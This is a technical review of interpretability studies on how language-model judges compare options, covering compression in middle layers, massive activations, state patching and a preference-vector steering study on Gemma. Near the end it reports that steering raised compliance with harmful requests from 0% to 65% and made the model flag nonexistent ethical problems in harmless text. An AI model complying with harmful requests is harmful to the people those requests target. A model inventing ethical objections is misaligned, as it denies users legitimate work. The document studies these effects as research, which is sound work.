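Four equal eigenvalues each have a share of 0.25, so the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is 1.18, because almost all the variation lies along one direction. Eliasof calls the layer with the lowest effective rank the bottleneck.

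The cross/self ratio is the average absolute covariance between tokens in different options, divided by the average between tokens in the same option. If these averages are 0.3 and 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. Eliasof measures the ratio at the last layer and interprets a higher value as more interaction between the options.

But covariance is symmetric, so the map can't show whether the first option influenced the second option's tokens. Tokens can also covary without any interaction. If a model encoded "a red car" and "a red van" in separate runs, their states would still covary because the phrases are alike. A fair baseline would be the same ratio calculated from options encoded separately, and only the excess over that baseline would suggest that one option had influenced another.

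### The depth profile

The 14 models come from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families. The benchmarks include PIQA (how to do everyday physical tasks), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text) and ARC (science questions). In 99.97% of 19,880 combinations of prompt and model, the effective rank was lowest between the first and last layers. It then rose by an average of 23 by the last layer.

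Eliasof also rewrote four of the benchmarks as choices between Candidate A and Candidate B, the format closest to a pairwise judge's prompt. The bottleneck stayed at about the same depth and had about the same minimum rank.

To link this profile to behaviour, Eliasof measured how accurately three models picked the right answer when their predictions were read from intermediate layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the effective rank was lowest near relative depth 0.11 (the output of layer 4) and accuracy was highest near 0.74 (the output of layer 21), so the "middle" stage begins quite early in this model. These depths are approximate because the nine depths tested were three or four layers apart. Accuracy also peaked after the bottleneck in Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B.

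### What the accuracy peak measures

The scoring method doesn't require the model to compare the options, so the late peak doesn't necessarily show that the model compares them long after compressing them. Each option's score is the average log-probability of its tokens. For example, an option whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores −1.54 and loses to an option that scores −1.2.

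For the accuracy measurements, Eliasof scored each option where it stood in the prompt, given only the text before it, and then picked the option with the highest score. The second option's score could therefore depend on the first option, but not the other way around. This procedure has the form of one-sided comparison, regardless of how the model would reach its own verdict. The peak at 0.74 is the depth at which the model best predicts the text of the right answer, but it may compare the options at a different depth.

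The peak also depends on how researchers read the layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied a logit lens to several models on multiple-choice benchmarks. In the larger models, accuracy stayed flat until 40–60% of the way through the network and then rose sharply. Linear probes on the same benchmarks did best at 25–75% depth and got worse after that. The logit lens also lagged behind patching in Mukherjee and Sitaram's pairwise judges.

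Part of the proposed order has some independent support, although the evidence is about separating texts by meaning rather than choosing between them. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that representations separated texts cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy, a related measure of spread, had started to rise again.

### Compression without a choice

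If compression were a step in choosing, it should weaken when the model has nothing to choose. Eliasof tested this in three models on four benchmarks. One version of the prompt replaced the instruction to choose with a neutral instruction to inspect the material and left every other token the same. Another replaced the options with placeholders of about the same length.

The table compares each changed prompt with the ordinary prompt. The overlap is 1 when both prompts compress over exactly the same layers. The last two columns show how much the changed prompt alters the rise from the bottleneck to the last layer, with 95% intervals.

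| Changed prompt | Overlap of compressed layers | Rise in covariance between options | Rise in cross/self ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect instead of choose | 0.996 | −0.048 (−0.162 to 0.018) | −0.007 (−0.036 to 0.006) |
| Placeholders instead of options | 0.947 | −0.327 (−0.700 to −0.027) | −0.073 (−0.121 to −0.006) |

Compression therefore isn't specific to choosing. It also appeared in all 140 settings in which models wrote answers to questions with no options listed.

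The later rise also isn't clearly specific to choosing an option. It was smaller with placeholders, so it depends on real content, but asking the model only to inspect the options made no clear difference. The model might compare any options it reads, whether or not it is told to. A simpler possibility is that related pieces of real text have related states.

The cross/self ratio also doesn't reliably track the model's choices. When Eliasof duplicated a wrong option, accuracy could fall a lot while the ratio barely changed.

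### Very large activations as an explanation

In many language models, the states of a few tokens contain values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that these values appear in the early layers, stay almost constant through most of the network and fade in the last few layers. The affected token is often the first in the prompt and tends to be an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention from many heads regardless of its meaning.

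Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that massive activations force the measured compression. Let M be the squared length of the large token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The strongest direction then accounts for at least

(M + αR) / (M + R)

of the total, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other states align with the large one. If M is 10,000 and R is 99, that share is at least 99%, even when α is zero.

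Unlike Eliasof's calculation, theirs doesn't subtract the average state, but subtracting it doesn't remove the effect. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. The first has a state of length 100, the other 99 have states of length 1, and all the states are perpendicular. After the subtraction, the covariance map has an effective rank of 1.1 with the first token and 98 without it. The other 99 states are the same in both cases, so the low rank doesn't mean that the model has compressed the information about the options.

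Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause directly by removing the first feed-forward network's contribution to the first token in Llama-3-8B. Entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sink disappeared. In Qwen2-7B, the massive activations develop in two stages, in the fourth and fifth layers. Removing one stage reduced the compression, and removing both eliminated it.

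Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the massive activations in Qwen2.5-7B to the feed-forward networks of layers 4 and 5. The output of layer 4 is at relative depth 0.11, exactly where Eliasof places the bottleneck in the main example. The last two layers cancel the large values, which would raise the effective rank again whether or not the model was comparing options.

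Massive activations would also explain why the bottleneck hardly moves when the prompt changes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations emerged at the same layer of Qwen3-4B for several kinds of task and for inputs from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so the effect doesn't depend on one.

The two phenomena also develop in a similar way during training. Eliasof found that Pythia-410M had no bottleneck before training and developed one as training went on. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations, attention sinks and compression emerged together in Pythia models after about 1,000 training steps.

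This account attributes the compression to massive activations rather than attention sinks. Sun and colleagues suppressed the massive activations by changing how the model normalises its states, and the sinks remained. They also found that suppressing either one doesn't necessarily make a model worse at predicting text. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes a model whose layers differ in width and which avoids the entropy collapse seen in a standard model's middle layers. If such models still choose well between options, the compressed stage isn't necessary for comparing options.

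### A control for the largest tokens

Massive activations probably account for much of the drop in effective rank, but confirming this would require recalculating Eliasof's maps without the tokens that have the largest activations. Eliasof doesn't report doing this and doesn't discuss attention sinks.

One of Eliasof's alternative measures rescales every token's state to the same length, but a very long first-token state can still distort it because the measure subtracts the average state before rescaling. With this measure, 91.3% of prompts still had a minimum inside the network. If the first token in the 100-token example had length 1,000, the subtraction would add the same vector of length 10 to every ordinary state of length 1. The ordinary states would then all point in nearly the same direction, even after rescaling.

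The same subtraction distorts the cross/self ratio. Tokens in different options would covary almost as strongly as tokens in the same option, so the ratio would be close to 1 even if the options had never interacted. Eliasof measures the ratio at the last layer, where the large values have mostly disappeared, so the distortion should be smaller there.

Some compression could remain after the control. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) includes an erratum about this problem. The first analysis included start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens, which have unusually large states. Excluding them increased the effective dimension, but it still rose and then fell through the layers.

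Researchers would also need to find the tokens with massive activations in each prompt instead of always dropping the first token. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B-v0.1 develops them at the first delimiter, such as a punctuation mark, when the prompt has no start token.

### Damaging the compressed layers

Eliasof tested whether the compressed layers matter by keeping only the strongest 25% or 50% of the map's directions at one layer, then running the rest of the network. The test used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. Keeping only 25% of the directions at the bottleneck lowered the final cross/self ratio by 0.12 and accuracy at choosing the answer's label by 7.2 percentage points. Edits within three layers of the bottleneck lowered the ratio more than edits six layers away.

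The controls weaken the case for a special compressed stage. Random noise of the same size lowered the ratio slightly more than the 25% edit and about as much as the 50% edit. The edit reduced accuracy more than every control did in only 2 of 12 settings. Its largest reduction in the ratio came within one layer of the bottleneck in only 1 of 12.

The edit also mixes information between positions, because each token's new state is a weighted sum of the states at all positions. The first option's tokens can therefore receive information from the second, which the causal mask normally prevents. Some of the damage may come from mixing the options in this way.

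### Replacing one candidate's states

The most direct experiment changes the model's internal representation of a single candidate:

1. Eliasof takes a multiple-choice prompt and makes a copy in which one candidate is different. The replacement has exactly the same number of tokens, so every token outside that candidate keeps its text and position.
2. The model runs on both prompts. At one layer, Eliasof copies the residual states over the replacement's tokens into the run on the original prompt and leaves the states at all other positions alone.
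3. The remaining layers run. Eliasof then scores the full text of each original candidate, and of the replacement, as a continuation of the prompt.
4. The replacement's margin is its average log-probability per token minus that of the best original candidate.

Patching at the bottleneck raised the margin by an average of 3.7. The replacement became the top choice in 9.9% of examples where it hadn't been before, with a 95% interval from 3.3% to 18.1%. The effect extended to nearby layers and had no distinct peak at the bottleneck.

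Eliasof planned 72 comparisons between the real patch and a control, covering two models, three benchmarks, two kinds of replacement and six controls. In 70 of them, the real patch raised the margin more than the control did, with a 95% interval above zero. The pooled results differ greatly between controls.

| Control | Margin increase from the real patch minus that from the control |
|---|---|
| States of an unrelated candidate | 3.5 |
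| Unrelated candidate from a question with the same answer label | 3.5 |
| Random noise of equal size | 3.7 |
| Randomised candidate states | 3.6 |
| Patch over part of the context | 0.5 |
| Patch at another position outside the candidates | 0.6 |

The last two controls patch a span of the same size in the wrong place and still produce most of the effect. They presumably copy the replacement's states there, because text before the changed candidate has identical states in both runs and copying those would change nothing. If so, the replacement becomes much more probable almost wherever its states appear in the prompt.

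Copying could explain this, because language models often repeat text from their input. The original candidates are in the prompt when Eliasof scores them. The replacement isn't, but the patch makes its words available to repeat. A margin increase of 3.7 multiplies the ratio of the replacement's typical per-token probability to the best original candidate's by about 40. The part of the increase that depends on patching the candidate's own position is 0.5 to 0.6, which multiplies that ratio by less than 2.

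The experiment shows that the states over a candidate carry information that later layers use, which all four hypotheses about judges predict. Like the patches at the verdict position, it doesn't show whether the copied states contain a finished score.

The gap between the untouched candidates would be more informative. Suppose B scores −1.2 and C scores −1.5. If the model scores each candidate separately, replacing A's states should leave the gap at 0.3. If the gap changes, B's or C's score depends on A, although copying could also change the gap when A shares words with one of them. Steering one option's tokens along a fixed direction reduces the copying problem because it doesn't insert another candidate's text.

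### From short options to long responses

The compression probably also occurs in response judges. Eliasof found it in instruction-tuned models using their official chat formats, and also while models wrote answers of up to 192 tokens. But because it appears in almost any prompt, it is weak evidence of how a model judges.

Even if massive activations didn't cause the compression, a low effective rank wouldn't mean that the model scores each response separately, or that the few remaining directions relate to quality.

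The evidence about comparison is harder to transfer to language-model judges. Multiple-choice options are often only a few words long, and Eliasof mostly ranks them by how probable their text is. A judge has to assess quality, and a bland response can be more probable than an original one. The judge also has to choose a response and output a verdict, whereas Eliasof usually compares the scores outside the model.

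Length also affects the covariance measure. Two five-token options have 25 pairs of tokens, while two 300-token responses have 90,000. If a ten-token phrase in one response contradicts a ten-token phrase in the other, the contradiction involves only 100 of those pairs, or about 0.1%. The model could base its verdict on that contradiction, and the average over all pairs would hardly change.

The candidate patch could work better on a response judge than on these benchmarks. Researchers could replace one fact in a response with a wrong one of the same token length, copy only that response's states, and measure the change in L for an immediate one-letter verdict. The judge would output a letter instead of the response's text, so making that text easier to repeat wouldn't directly raise the response's score.

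## Steering the value of one option in a choice between tasks

Adding a fixed vector to the activations over one option reduces the copying problem in Eliasof's candidate patches. If the vector represents how much the model values an option, the model should choose the option it was added to more often.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Gemma-3-27B, an open-weights chat model with 62 layers. The model chose one of two tasks and then did it, rather than judging responses.

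### From choices to a preference vector

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, gives the prompt, which contains two tasks, labelled A and B, and instructions to choose one, name it and complete it. The tasks came from five collections, which include real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests.

The researchers turned the choices into one number per task, called its utility μ, using a Thurstonian model:

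P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ_A is 0.9 and μ_B is 0.4, the model should choose A about 69% of the time. In the earlier report, each task took part in about 15 comparisons, and utilities from repeated runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones.

The Thurstonian model has the same form as separate scoring without a position offset, apart from the shape of the curve. So, as with Bradley–Terry ratings, the utilities alone aren't evidence that Gemma scored each task separately. The utilities also don't fit every choice, which is why the earlier report puts the highest accuracy a probe could reach at about 87%. The other 13% could come from randomness, order effects or a real dependence on the competing task.

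Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma each task alone, recorded the residual stream at the end of the user's message, and trained a linear probe on it to predict the task's utility. The probe's weights define a direction in the residual stream, which the researchers call the preference vector. Because the input contained only one task, the vector can't come from a comparison between two texts.

At layer 32, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.825 with the utilities of held-out tasks. The earlier report's probe, at layer 31, correctly predicted 77% of Gemma's choices between two new tasks. Its correlation with the utilities was 0.86 on familiar topics and 0.82 on topics left out of training. A probe trained on text embeddings from a separate 8-billion-parameter model did worse, especially on unfamiliar topics, so the preference probe probably uses more than the subject of the task.

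Kirin's separate scores predicted only 61% to 65% of human preferences between replies. But Gilg and colleagues were predicting the model's own choices between tasks, and two tasks such as a maths problem and a short story differ far more than two replies to the same question.

### Adding the vector to the task tokens

For the main intervention, Gilg and colleagues put both tasks in the prompt, added the vector over one task's tokens and subtracted it over the other's. The vector's strength went up to 6% of the average norm of the residual stream at that layer. They tested 150 pairs, with a balance of harmless and harmful tasks, and presented each pair in both orders.

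At layer 23, the chance that Gemma chose a given task rose by 94 percentage points from the strongest downward steering to the strongest upward steering. The effect depends on the steering vector's direction as well as its size. In the earlier report, the preference vector changed the choice by about 17 points, while a random vector of equal size changed it by an average of −0.8 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

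The effect was much smaller in the earlier report, probably because that report used the vector from layer 31, past the most effective layers, and a push of only 3%. The newer figure may be slightly too high. Gilg and colleagues picked layer 23 using 50 pairs, and 38 of the 150 test pairs shared at least one task with those 50. They also chose the 6% limit after seeing the results. Those choices alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

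Steering only one task had about half the effect, a difference of 49.8 points between pushing it down and pushing it up. The table shows how often Gemma, playing an evil character, chose the target task in both experiments. The paper gives the endpoints for this case.

| Edit | Target task pushed down | Target task pushed up |
|---|---|---|
| Target task only | 25.7% | 71.9% |
| Both tasks, in opposite directions | 5.9% | 94.1% |

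### Whether the effect adds up like a score

Separate scoring predicts this pattern. If adding the vector to A raises s(A) by 0.5, L(A,B) should rise by 0.5, and subtracting the vector from B should raise L by another 0.5. The vector also comes from tasks that Gemma read alone, so a value the model can represent without a competing task can decide a choice between two tasks. The verdict-position patches in response judges couldn't show this, because they replaced the whole state after the judge had read both responses.

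Separate scoring also predicts that the two effects add up exactly. In the table, pushing the target up raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.94, and pushing it down lowers them to −1.06. The baseline is 0 because each task in a pair takes a turn as the target. Raising one task and lowering the other should therefore give log-odds of 2.00, or an 88% chance of choosing the raised task, but the model chose it 94.1% of the time.

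This doesn't refute separate scoring, because the percentages are averages over many pairs. Suppose the target starts 3 behind in log-odds in half the pairs and 3 ahead in the other half, and each push raises its log-odds by 2. On average, the target is then chosen 63% of the time after one push and 87% after two, although doubling the log-odds of 63% would predict only about 74%. The log-odds of each pair would be a better test, because under separate scoring, steering A should raise them by the same amount whatever B is.

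When both tasks were harmless, nearly all of the one-task effect came from pushing a task down. Pushing a task up left the model choosing it about half the time. When at least one task was harmful, pushing a task up or down had similar effects.

A ceiling on a task's value would explain this. If values can't exceed 1.0 and a harmless task already has 0.9, adding 0.5 raises it by only 0.1, but subtracting 0.5 lowers it by the full 0.5. The results for the evil character give some support to this explanation. That character dislikes harmless tasks, so their values have more room to rise, and pushing one up made the model choose that task more than 70% of the time. A judge could have such a ceiling and still score each response separately.

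Alternatively, any disturbance to a task's tokens might make the task less attractive. If the disturbance lowers the task's value by 0.5 and the vector shifts it by 0.5, steering up has no net effect and steering down lowers the value by 1.0. The random vector in the earlier report wouldn't reveal this drop, because it disturbed both tasks equally. Adding a random vector to only one task would measure it. But the drop would have to be much smaller for harmful tasks, so a ceiling seems more likely.

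### Where steering works and where the probe reads best

Steering was most effective between layers 17 and 26, peaking at layer 23 (relative depth 0.37). Probe accuracy was highest in later layers, with a plateau between layers 26 and 35. The probe at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, peaked at layer 32 (relative depth 0.52).

If attention has already moved a task's value to later positions by around layer 26, changing the value at the task's own tokens in later layers would have little effect, even though a probe can still read it. But the two measurements also use different positions and prompts. The probe reads the end-of-turn token after a single task, while steering changes the task tokens in a prompt that contains both tasks.

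Gilg and colleagues tested whether the choice moves to the end-of-turn token by copying that token's state from a run with the tasks in the opposite order. They ran all 4,950 pairs of 100 tasks in both orders. Copying the state at all layers changed the choice in 56.9% of cases. When they copied it at a single layer, the effect was near zero up to layer 24, above half from layer 28 to layer 34, and near zero again from layer 35.

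These results suggest that the values over the task tokens matter until about layer 26, and that the model then reads the choice from the end-of-turn token between layers 28 and 34. The second stage covers relative depths of about 0.45 to 0.55, close to the 0.58 at which patches first flipped verdicts in Mukherjee and Sitaram's response judges. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative. As in those judges, the copied state could hold two values or a finished comparison, because copying either would change the choice.

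They then varied the prompt that received the copied state. In a set of 200 cases, the ordinary patch changed the choice about 84% of the time. Labeling the tasks 1 and 2 instead of A and B lowered the rate to about 75%, so the state holds more than the letter A or B. Replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to about 31%.

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the token stores both the preferred place in the prompt and the preferred task, and that the patch is reliable when these agree. But this doesn't fit the design they describe, which reverses the order of the tasks. If the source run chose a poem in second place, the poem is in first place in the run that receives the patch, so information about the place and information about the task would favour different options. The patch works better when the same tasks are present, but it isn't clear why.

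### Whether the model normally uses the vector

Steering shows that a value attached to one task can drive the choice, but not that it normally does. Gilg and colleagues tested whether it normally does by removing the preference vector's direction from every token at one or more layers. The model's usual choice stayed the same on 98% to 99% of pairs, including when they removed the direction at layer 23. Removing random directions had more effect, leaving the choice the same on 75% to 96% of pairs.

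They suggest that the information behind the choice is spread over many directions, so the model can do without this one. They also consider whether removing any single direction from a 5,376-dimensional state is too small a change to matter, but removing random directions did change choices, which counts against that explanation. Gemma could still score each task separately using several directions, but the scores aren't stored only in the preference vector.

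The steering result also hasn't carried over to a second model. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe's predictions correlated with held-out utilities at 0.946, but steering changed the choice by only 6 points at the best of six layers. Making the vector much stronger didn't reproduce the effect. This pilot used only 10 pairs. Qwen also sends each token through a small subset of its feed-forward components, which may make steering at one layer less effective.

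The earlier report also steered Gemma while it rated a single task. Adding the vector to the task's tokens had no noticeable effect on the rating, but adding it at the start of the model's turn changed the rating in two of three formats. If ratings and choices both used the same value over the task's tokens, steering those tokens should have changed the rating too. But that experiment used the vector that had only a modest effect on choices, so researchers would need to repeat it at layer 23 before concluding that ratings and choices use different values.

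### How context changes a task's value

A task's probe score depends on what comes before the task in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues wrote ten-sentence biographies for Gemma to adopt, each in two versions that differed only in whether one sentence expressed a strong interest in a subject or a dislike of it. They ranked 50 tasks by how much each task's probe score differed between the two versions. The task about that subject ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons.

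The probe therefore tracks both the task's content and changes in what the model prefers. This also shows how one-sided comparison could occur. If one earlier sentence can change a task's value, an earlier task might too, since the causal mask lets the second task's tokens draw on the first.

Steering the first task could therefore change the value of the second. Suppose the vector adds 0.5 to A's value and, when A comes first, also lowers B's by 0.2. The log-odds in favour of A would then rise by 0.7 with A first but by only 0.5 with B first, because B's tokens can't draw on a task that comes after them. Pooling the two orders would hide this difference. Researchers could look for it by reporting the orders separately, or by steering the first task while holding the model's hidden states on the second fixed.

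### Whether the vector changes with the persona

A persona is a character that a prompt or further training makes the model adopt. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character, and trained a separate probe for each and for the default assistant. A probe trained on one persona always predicted a second persona's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did. The assistant's vector also steered choices under every prompted persona, including the evil one, whose preferences oppose the assistant's.

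But the average cosine similarity between the vectors was only 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Very different weights can still give similar predictions, so the low similarity doesn't prove that the personas use different features. The probes' predictions for a new persona were also closer to the training persona's utilities than to the new persona's.

Probes failed to transfer more clearly when a persona was fine-tuned into the weights. In a version of Qwen trained to be sadistic, the default assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's utilities. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas". The later version claims only that some preference information transfers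 between prompted personas.

This suggests that researchers studying response judges should fit the vector under the same instructions they use for judging. A vector that changes with the instructions isn't evidence against separate scoring, because separate scoring assumes a fixed prompt.

### The missing experiment on response judges

A choice between tasks favours separate scoring because the options, such as a maths problem and a poem, have little content to compare. Two responses to the same question can contradict each other or make the same point in different detail. The vector may also represent willingness to act rather than quality, since steering every token along it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

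One experiment by Gilg and colleagues comes closer to judging text. They steered a single passage in a long business prompt while Gemma worked on the request. Steering a harmless passage downward made Gemma report an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 0% without steering. Steering a neutral passage of similar length elsewhere in the prompt downward produced such reports 2% of the time. The vector can therefore affect how the model assesses a particular piece of text, at least in the nine scenarios they tested.

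In a limited search, we found no study that adds a value vector to one response's tokens in a pairwise judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram steered response judges along directions for position and length bias, which changed the verdict in about 67% of cases. Their steering had more effect at later layers, whereas steering over Gemma's task tokens stopped working at those layers. We would expect this difference if they steered at the verdict position, where a late change is close to the output.

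Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that controls choices about what is preferable and also represents agreement that a statement is true. Steering a judge along such a direction at the verdict position could simply make it more likely to agree.

To run the missing experiment, researchers could fit a vector to a judge's assessments of single responses and add it over response A, while varying response B. If the judge scores responses separately, L(A,B) should rise by the same amount for every B and in both orders, as long as the scores aren't near a limit. If L(A,B) rises by 0.5 when B makes different points but by only 0.1 when B contradicts A, the judge probably isn't just combining two independent scores.
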